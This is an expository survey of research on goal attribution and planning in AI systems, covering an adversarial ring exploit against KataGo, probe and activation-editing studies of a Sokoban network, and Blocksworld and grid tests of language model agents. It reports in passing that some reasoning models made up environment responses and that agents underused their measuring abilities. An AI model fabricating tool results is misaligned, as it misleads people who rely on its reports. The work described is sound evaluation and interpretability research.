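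The attacker is a poor Go player. In a month on a public server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice on the research team also beat it. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but ordinary amateurs beat the attacker, so wins in Go aren't always transitive.

### A ring of stones

The attack exploits a mistake KataGo makes about which groups are safe. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The attacker first places a small clump of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the clump with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside.

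KataGo's ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. KataGo could still save it, usually by capturing the enemy stones inside it, and a player with only a few months' experience might find the right move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the last liberties and captures the whole ring, which decides the game. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

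David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes partial counts along a group from each stone to the next. This works for a chain with two ends, but on a ring a count can travel all the way around and be added to the total again. In a comment on Du's post, he argued that the network probably overcounts eyes. Groups with two eyes are almost always safe whatever surrounds them, so a network that counted one eye twice would rate a doomed group as almost certainly safe.

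An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the ring itself matters. When they broke a ring by changing one or two stones, which hardly affected the real state of the game, many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the position very differently. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels.

Rings are rare in normal play. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about Go and AI robustness, argues that self-play therefore gives the network too little data to learn rings well, and that what the network learns from other fights between large groups doesn't carry over.

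### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from passing information only between neighboring points. For each defense they trained new attackers:

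| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers won by capturing rings. The nine-round defender reliably beat the attackers it had trained against, but not new ones. It also lost 66 percent of its games to the undefended KataGo of 2022 at 4,096 visits, so the defensive training seems to have weakened its ordinary play somewhat. The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design isn't the cause of the vulnerability, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training. They report that a network mixing both designs was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.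 No defense that withstands a newly trained attacker seems to have appeared since.

One attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo sacrificed two stones where the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, and the sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack won 91 percent of games against KataGo with 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

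### Wrong about the board, or never aiming to win?

These losses can be interpreted in two ways. KataGo may still aim to win but misjudge which groups are safe. Or "it aims to win" may only ever have described its play in ordinary games, and not in positions with rings.

The losses are consistent with both readings, so separating them takes other evidence. If KataGo aims to win and misjudges the ring, correcting its evaluation should be enough to correct its play. If "aims to win" only summarizes how it plays, there is no reason to expect a corrected evaluation to change its moves. Wang and colleagues chose ten positions that were KataGo's last chance to win games it had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. That favors the first reading, although these positions came from games against an earlier, weaker attacker.

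This result is not surprising for the complete engine, because its search is built to prefer moves that lead to better evaluations. The network alone is a harder case, because its policy head doesn't use the value head's output. A researcher could take a position with a ring, set the suspicious channels in layer 26 to their values for the broken ring, and check whether the policy head now favors a defensive move. Nobody seems to have published this test.

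A false belief should also affect more than one kind of decision. If KataGo treats rings as safe, it should fail to attack its opponent's rings as well as to defend its own. If it only has a habit of not defending rings, there is no reason to expect it to fail to attack them.

The first reading, that the program tries to win but doesn't notice when a ring is in danger, has already been useful for prediction. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then used the attack without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Dennett would recognize this reading, since it uses a goal and a mistaken belief to predict what the program will do.

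But as the theorem by McGregor and colleagues implies, an observer who is free to invent false beliefs can make any deterministic behavior look rational. The first reading is therefore informative only if the false belief is simple and still explains the behavior in new cases. The defenses count somewhat against this reading, because retrained versions of KataGo handled the rings they had seen but failed on rings with a slightly different shape inside, which people defend just as easily. An accurate description of the belief would need a growing list of exceptions, including the gift of two stones.

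On balance, the first reading fits the engine better. It explains why KataGo's estimate of its chances stays high while it ignores the danger, why more search often helps, and why one short description let a person beat it. The second reading is right about the evidence available before 2022. Thousands of ordinary games supported the claim that KataGo would play to win in similar positions, but almost none tested it on rings.

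### The same engine with four scores

This is distribution shift applied to goal attribution, and it affects any score that averages over positions. Take MEG, the measure of how much better a goal predicts a system's moves than random choice does. Suppose that half the legal moves in every test position preserve a win, and that KataGo chooses one of them 95 percent of the time in ordinary positions but only 5 percent of the time in ring positions. If it makes a sound choice in a share q of all the test positions, its score per move is

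q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q)).

| Share of test positions with a ring | Sound choices overall | Score, with a minus sign if worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.9% | 0.49 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| All | 5% | −0.49 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A tester who samples normal games will get a high score whether or not the engine has this weakness. That score is correct for normal games, and sampling more of them won't reveal the problem. Testing only ring positions makes the engine look as if it is trying to lose.

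That second conclusion would also be wrong, because the calculation uses the true value of each move, while KataGo was acting on a false estimate. Using KataGo's own evaluations as the utilities would raise the score again but, as with Stockfish, would show only that the engine follows its evaluations.

Random sampling will rarely find such positions, but an opponent can be trained to look for them. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats the system. Against the nine-round defender, an attacker trained with about 5 percent as much compute won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Testers could report a figure like this beside a goal-directedness score to show how much effort went into finding positions where the attributed goal stops predicting the moves.

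## A Sokoban player that learned to plan

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked target squares in a small warehouse. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. In the version that researchers use, each level is an eight-by-eight area with walls, four boxes and four targets. Since there is no opponent, a plan is easier to define than in chess. It consists of a route for each box to a target and a path for the player that makes those pushes possible.

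Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a neural network with no built-in planning component to play Sokoban. Each of its three layers keeps a list of numbers for every square and updates it from the neighboring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries the numbers over to the next move, so it can reuse earlier computation. It learned by trial and error from a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step.

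This training is model-free in Dolan and Dayan's sense, but the finished network might still look ahead if doing so earns the most reward.

### Three signs of planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior rather than mechanism. They asked whether a definition based on mechanism should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Ruoss and colleagues later tried to build something close to such a network from Stockfish. Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning: a planner should cope with situations it has never met, learn from fairly few examples, and do better when it has more time to compute.

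The network did well on the first two. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of new levels, while three networks with some built-in structure for planning solved between 56 and 84 percent. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Although it had trained only on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by just 3.5 points on levels with seven. These results rule out memorized solutions but not good rules of thumb, which would also carry over to new levels.

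For the third sign, the researchers held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network went on computing. The player then solved about 5 percentage points more of a harder set of levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same design again and found that six extra steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 points, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. The extra steps also turned about 2 percent of levels from solved to unsolved. Because the gain is small and soon stops, it is weaker evidence than the steady improvement of chess engines over many doublings of their search.

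Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, devised a more telling version of the time test. In their levels, a corridor has a target in its only entrance and a second box and target at the far end. The player starts beside a box that it can push straight onto the entrance target. Doing so earns a reward at once but seals the corridor and ruins the level, so the player has to push that box out of the way instead. The longer the corridor, the more time the network needed:

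| Length of corridor | Extra steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Each extra step of computation let the network handle a corridor about four squares longer. A general benefit from more computation, such as KataGo's gain from averaging over rotated boards, wouldn't be expected to follow this pattern. But information spreads through this network mostly from square to neighboring square, so even a crude signal that there is a box at the end of the corridor would take longer to arrive if the corridor were longer. The test therefore can't show whether the network is transmitting a plan or only a signal of this kind.

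### Reading a plan off the squares

To find out, Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of the same design. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- Will the player step onto this square again, and if so, from which side?
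- Will the player push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction?

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. With five possible answers (four directions and "never"), each probe had 160 adjustable weights, too few to work out a route through a warehouse. As a baseline, the researchers trained similar probes on the board itself. The right answer for most squares is "never", so they reported F1 scores, which stay low if a probe always gives the most common answer.

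| Probe for the direction of box pushes | From the middle layer | From the board |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Three-by-three patch | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.42 |

The ranges cover the four directions. For the player's own path, the single-square probe scored 0.82 to 0.83. The baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a probe on the board covers only a small patch, while the network's numbers can include information from the whole level.

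Bush and colleagues also tested a rival idea, that the network stores a numbered list of its next actions. Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even with access to a whole layer. The network seems instead to store its plan as directions marked on a map of the board.

Drawing the decoded arrows on the board shows the plan as it forms. Lines of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one level, the first route took a box through a short corridor, where the box would have cut the player off from another box and its target. Within a few passes through the layers, the arrows switched to a longer route around. In other levels, the routes for two boxes at first led to the same target, and then one of them changed. When the player had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan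 grew closer and closer to the moves the player later made.

### Rewriting it

Bush and colleagues could steer the Sokoban player by editing its network's activity, whereas Jenner's team could not steer Leela's network to a chosen move this way. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box can be pushed to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route.

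| Layer edited | Player's path, probe patterns | Player's path, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns of similar size did surprisingly well on average, though their success varied widely between patterns. The decoded plans are more persuasive than the percentages because, in the published examples, arrows also appeared along the rest of the long route, which nobody had edited.

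Another edit improved the network's play on a set of 200 corridor levels, all of which it fails without extra time. Bush and colleagues wrote a single arrow into the middle layer to mark the player's step into the corridor, and the network then solved many of the levels. The arrow carries no information about the box beside the player, so the network apparently inferred that the box must not go onto that square, as it does when it has time to extend the path back from the far end.

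These were handmade levels with a clear alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single pushes in ordinary hard levels, and the player made the push they had chosen in 49 percent of cases. In 82.5 percent of cases, they could get it to push in at least one of the three other directions. The gap is partly because edits tend to fail when the push would obviously ruin the level. When the researchers stopped editing, the player usually found a better plan and followed it.

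The plans appear early in training. Bush and colleagues examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The versions whose plans the probes could read well were also the ones that benefited from extra time. One would expect this if the network uses the extra time to work on its plan, but it is only a correlation, and many things improve together early in training.

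### Walking in circles

A player with this network sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops in levels of medium difficulty and concluded that the loops give the network more time to compute.

Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage. On hard levels, the decoded plan is worse when a loop begins (an F1 score of 0.51) than at the same point in other levels (0.68). It then improves about 60 percent faster per step than it does outside loops. Holding the player still for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops. The researchers also replaced loops with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60 percent of levels, the player then followed the same course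 as it had after the loop for at least the next 30 steps.

Finally, they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller this penalty was, the more the networks stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on the two hardly changed.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate. That may be too strong, because a probe trained to detect whether the player was in a loop did poorly. The network may just dither while its plan is unsettled, and training put little pressure on it to stop because the dithering prevents fatal pushes. Either way, a behavioral test that compares each move with the best one available on the board will count pacing as a failure to pursue the goal, even though pacing helps a player with limited computation per move reach that goal.

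### Where the arrows are

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the arrows can be read without probes. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square, and found that many of them encode the arrows directly. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means the player will push a box right from there. Some channels hold pushes due within about ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can represent two boxes crossing the same square at different times in different directions.

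The team classified 59 channels as holding parts of routes. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. The reduction was 10.5 percent when the team did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3 percent for a random 37 of the 59. Editing the box channels directly changed the player's next action as intended in 86.3 percent of cases, slightly more often than editing with probes did.

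Since the channels have known meanings, the researchers could read the method for building a route from the weights that connect them:

1. Weights that read the board start short pieces of route beside the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Other weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
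3. Walls produce negative numbers. The extending weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets another branch grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

The team confirmed the last two steps with experiments in particular levels. When it forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, the route ran straight through it. When it cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. The team found the same main parts in four more networks it had trained separately. The competition between directions emerged after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

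In 2024, the same group found no mechanism for choosing between plans and suggested, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. Later findings show that it develops alternative routes, abandons those that fail and chooses among the rest. It chooses by the strength of activity on a square, whereas a chess engine compares the predicted results of complete plans, so this is search only in a loose sense. Nobody has explained how the network decides which box to push next.

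This evidence is much stronger than the look-ahead experiments on Leela could provide. In Sokoban, researchers can decode a nearly complete plan at any moment, watch it change, rewrite it, and trace much of its construction to particular weights. Much of the difference probably comes from the system being studied. The Sokoban network has only about 1.3 million parameters, its player has no opponent to predict, and a route on a grid suits a network that stores numbers by square. Plans in other networks may well be harder to read.

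### Can the target change without the route?

The successful edits are evidence that the player has a plan, but not that it has a separate goal. They all changed how it got the boxes to the targets, and none gave it something else to achieve. If the player had a separate goal, a researcher should be able to change that goal and leave the network to find the new route.

The 2024 study comes closest to such a test. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target would receive the next box, then used it to edit the network's activity. The probe was mediocre, with an F1 score of 0.54, and the edits had the intended effect in only 4.6 percent of cases, or 13.2 percent when any alternative counted. This doesn't show that the destination is fixed. On the map of arrows, a box's target is just the square where its route ends, so the network may have no separate record of it to edit.

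The network has channels that mark where the targets are. A researcher could add a false target to these channels, or erase a real one, and see whether the routes change to match. The edit would also have to block the weights that read the targets directly from the board. Even a success would be ambiguous, because the edit would change what the network registers about the level and could leave its goal unchanged.

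The weights that start routes at targets, rather than at some other kind of square, are the best candidate for the goal. They are distinct from the weights that extend the routes, which roughly matches the division between a goal and an optimization process that the mechanistic definition requires. If changing only the starting weights made routes grow backward from, say, the squares beside a wall, and the player then pushed boxes there by sensible routes around obstacles, the network would meet that definition more clearly than any other player without built-in search. No such experiment seems to have been published.

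Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues an objective, possibly a different one from the objective it was trained on. Their evidence is a level with two routes from a box to a target, 7 and 13 squares long. They loaded both routes into the network's memory with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network thus seems to favor whichever route connects first and most strongly, whereas the training reward penalizes every step. In normal play, the network's preference nearly always matches the reward, because short routes connect sooner.

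Some evidence from less artificial situations also fits a network for which any finished route will do. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall in the middle of a level to open a shortcut, the network kept to its longer existing route in two of their five published examples. When they added a wall that blocked a planned route, it found another in all five. These results bear on the objection one could raise that a memory with two half-finished routes would hardly arise in play, and that connecting first is just the network's way of finding short routes.

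Two other observations suggest that its goal is narrower than finishing the level. Bush and colleagues showed the network boards with no player on them, where no plan could be carried out, and it still drew routes from boxes to targets. They take this as evidence of a search whose implicit goal is to connect the two. It could equally be a routine that the presence of boxes and targets triggers. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the player pushes one box onto a target, pushes it off again to make room for a second box, and repeats this indefinitely. The rewards for the pushes cancel out and each step carries a penalty, so a player aiming for either reward or a finished level would stop. "Connect each box to a target" predicts the behavior better than "solve the puzzle" does, although both descriptions fit the 99 percent of ordinary levels that such a network solves.

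## Language model agents in block-stacking and grid-world tasks

Training built a single task into the Sokoban network's weights, whereas a language model gets its task from a prompt. Developers increasingly run language models as agents, which choose an action, see the result and choose again. An agent that does badly may lack the necessary skills, or it may have them and make little use of them. Weak chess players raise the same doubt, because they can look like players with no interest in winning. The doubt is easier to resolve with a language model, because a tester can ask the model to do each part of the task separately.

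### Effort and ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* treats goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has to reach the goal in its prompt. The method has three steps:

1. Split the task into sub-skills and test the model on each one separately.
2. Simulate how well an agent with exactly those sub-skills would do on the whole task if it used them fully.
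3. Place the model's actual performance on a scale that runs from random behavior to the simulated result.

In symbols,

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

where each R is an average result. A score of 1 means full use of the model's abilities and 0 means no better than random. A score above 1 would mean that the tester had underestimated the model.

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The possible towers measure 14, 16 and 18 cm, so random choice averages 16 cm. Suppose a separate test shows that the model's estimate of a block's height is always 1.5 cm too high or 1.5 cm too low, equally often. If the model picks the two blocks with the highest estimates, it will always include the tallest block. It will choose the 6 cm block over the 8 cm block only if it overestimates the first and underestimates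 the second, which happens a quarter of the time. Full use of its ability would therefore average ¾ × 18 + ¼ × 16 = 17.5 cm. If the model's towers actually average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 16) / (17.5 − 16) = 0.67. A model with perfect estimates and the same 17 cm average would score only 0.5, because full use of its ability would average 18 cm.

The experiments used Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height.

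| Task | What the model has to do | Sub-skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random disruptions | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
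| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

The last two tasks have two kinds of disruption. The first replaces one action in five with a random action, and the second adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one status update in five.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but left them out because they often made up the environment's responses. The eight models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, although the same method would apply to current models unchanged.

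No model reached full goal-directedness on Information Gathering or the Combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their shortfall could be due to chance. The models usually fell short because they measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the height for a larger task than when finding the height was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. In another run, its four readings of a single block ranged from 7.08 to 10.20 cm, so one reading is a weak basis for choosing between blocks.

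Goal-directedness scores differ from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built towers as well within the larger task as in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement by itself but did no better than the others on the whole task, which lowered their scores.

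The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. The order was similar, except among the Gemini models, in a further test where a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model stayed well below its simulated best.

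Longer tasks also require longer conversations, which can worsen a model's performance for reasons unrelated to effort. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the sub-tasks one after another in a single long conversation. The models mostly did better this way than on the undivided task, so length explains at most part of the shortfall. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash.

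The method assumes that models try harder on the short tests than on the long ones. If a model makes little effort on both, the method underestimates its ability, which lowers its simulated best performance and raises its goal-directedness score. The method also assumes that the model can combine its skills. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always could, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

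A low score also reflects only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing that goal quite well. Similarly, a learned preference for caution seems to keep Leela's chess network from playing combinations it has found. "Lack of effort" would be a poor description of Leela's behavior, and perhaps of the models' behavior in Blocksworld too.

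Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability could help with unreachable goals, such as cheese for a stone that can't move. The stone's random, actual and best results are all equal, so the formula gives 0/0. That is arguably the right answer, since nothing the stone does could be evidence about its goals.

### Policies that suit many rewards

The Blocksworld method needs a stated goal and a task that divides neatly into parts. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for a test that needs neither. They define a policy as goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give a reward in only a few situations. Winning at chess is a sparse reward because it comes only at the end of the game, and a player who wins must usually have prepared for it many moves earlier.

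Their score compares two ways of producing a policy:

G = P(policy | draw a reward at random, then optimize for it) / P(policy | draw a policy at random).

For example, in a world with two rooms, A and B, an agent can stay in its current room or move to the other, so there are four policies. Being in each room gives a random reward. The best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there, so settling in A and settling in B are each optimal half the time. Always staying put and always moving are never optimal, ties aside. Each policy has a ¼ chance of being drawn at random, so the two that settle in one room score ½ ÷ ¼ = 2 and the other two score 0.

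This is one answer to the objection that every behavior maximizes some utility function. The score depends on how many ordinary rewards the policy would suit, so a reward tailored to a single odd policy hardly affects it.

This count is infeasible in a large world, so Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. A policy's score is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the policy came from optimization, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. The same calculation can compare sparse rewards with rewards spread over every state.

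In 10,000 random worlds with ten states each, the best clue to whether a policy had been optimized was how often it stayed in the same state. Optimized policies did so less often and kept more states within reach. But the classifiers couldn't separate policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. In a larger simulation, where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, a more elaborate classifier did separate them. It failed an important check, though, because the taxi's rating hardly changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of its actions so that it got stuck in loops. The classifier had apparently learned to detect how often the taxi stayed in place.

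The researchers then tried the idea on copies of Llama-2-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023, which they trained on math problems. The "dense" copies learned from every token of the text, and the "sparse" copies from a single random token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two by their internal activity. When tested on copies trained with a different set of problems, it rated the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by copies that had learned from ten tokens, and then the dense copies. Its accuracy on the dense copies was above 70 percent.

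That result is about how a model was trained, and its connection to goals is doubtful. If the single token is chosen at random each time, the sparse signal has the same average as the dense one but is noisier. Both copies are learning the same thing, so there is no obvious reason for one to become more far-sighted. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that nobody has a reliable set of goal-directed and undirected models to check such a classifier against. They also warn against assuming that a certain kind of training produces goal-directed models, since they set out to test that assumption.

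### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioral tests with probes. It studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a navigation task. The model receives a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal. It writes out some reasoning and then moves one square up, down, left or right. The grids are 7 to 15 squares wide and range from open floors to mazes. The researchers used an ordinary route-finding program to calculate the shortest routes, so they could mark every move as right or wrong.

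The model's moves lay on a shortest route 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors and chose correctly 66.6 percent of the time in mazes.

The researchers then rotated the grids by 90 degrees, reflected them, exchanged rows for columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, but some alter the text greatly, so that two squares that were side by side in a row end up a line apart in the text. Across 300 pairs of grids, neither the model's success rate nor the accuracy of its moves changed significantly. A model that relied on a habit such as favoring moves to the right should have done worse on some versions. The test measures overall shifts, so it could miss gains on some grids that cancel out losses on others.

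Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. In these grids, 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of these runs, compared with 75.5 percent on matching grids without a key.

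Removing the door is a version of Kenton and colleagues' test for telling goals from means, in which the experimenter breaks the link between the two. The model passed in 83 percent of runs, leaving the key alone once it was no longer useful. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the failures reflect an association between keys and progress in games that the model learned in training. The prompt may also have contributed. It explained at length how keys and doors work, even for grids without a door, and a reader could take that as a hint that the key mattered.

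The team abandoned one further experiment, in which fog hid part of the grid. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps and walked toward dead ends it had already seen, and so did the much stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking. The researchers could not tell whether the models lacked skill or goal-directedness. Testing memory and route-finding separately, as in Blocksworld, might have helped.

### The map inside the model

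Arghal and colleagues recorded GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity just before it began to reason and just after it finished, to find out what the model represents about the grid. One probe used this activity and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal.

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
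| Contents of a square | 75% | 60% | – |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps | – |

The decoded map is imprecise. Before reasoning, the probe correctly labeled the agent's square in 72 to 100 percent of cases and the goal's square in 83 to 99 percent, depending on grid size, but it often gave neighboring squares the same label. Its best guess for either position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. Both positions became harder to decode after reasoning. A linear probe performed much worse than this non-linear one, with 39.1 percent accuracy on 11-by-11 grids compared with 75.7 percent.

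Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from a general picture of the grid to the choice of the next move. However, by the second moment the model has just written out its reasoning, which may already include the move, and this could explain why the activity contains it too. Predictions several moves ahead are well above random guessing, but a probe could also beat guessing by learning only that routes often continue in a straight line. Larger probes did not do consistently better, so the probe was probably not solving the maze by itself.

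The decoded maps are most useful for interpreting mistakes. A false belief can explain why KataGo neglects a threatened ring, but that explanation is weak if the observer can invent any belief that fits. Here, the researchers first decoded the belief from the network and then calculated the best move on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

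This is limited evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. Two of the four directions often lie on a shortest route, so some wrong moves will fit a slightly wrong map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did in nearly every condition. The decoded map did better only when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal.

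It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. The team took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers did change it, but at the tokens that describe the grid, this is close to showing the model the other grid. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, when researchers rewrote a decoded plan, the network usually followed the new one. The information in GPT-OSS-20B may be spread over many layers, or the probes may have detected a by-product that doesn't affect the decision.

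### Choosing the rhyme first

The best evidence that language models look ahead within a single pass comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". When the model reached the end of the first line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a candidate for the last word of the second. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted activity for "green", the model could end the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

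This meets the definition of look-ahead used for Leela, since a representation of a later word influences the choice of earlier ones. The evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders could not inspect, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?*. They repeated the test with a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To push a model from one rhyme toward another, they averaged its activity over many first lines with each rhyme, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5 and added the result at a single token near the end of the first line. This usually changed the rhyme about as reliably as the model could rhyme without the intervention.

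They also tested whether the middle of the line prepares for its ending. They took a second line that a model had written, deleted its last word, removed the first line so that nothing indicated a rhyme, and had the model fill in the gap. Every model restored a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words in between had been leading toward that rhyme. The method also works outside poetry. If the answer to a question is going to be "elephant", a model has to write "an" before it, and changing the planned answer at the question mark also changed the article.

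These experiments show that even small models prepare some of their words in advance. But a rhyme is a small thing to plan, and none of the experiments shows a model comparing several complete lines before choosing one. They also provide no evidence about what a model is trying to achieve with the poem.

### One goal, many networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all, mainly because one goal can be realized in many ways. Two systems that both seek cheese may work quite differently inside, and even a single system may contain several mechanisms for seeking it. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one case may therefore miss it in another.

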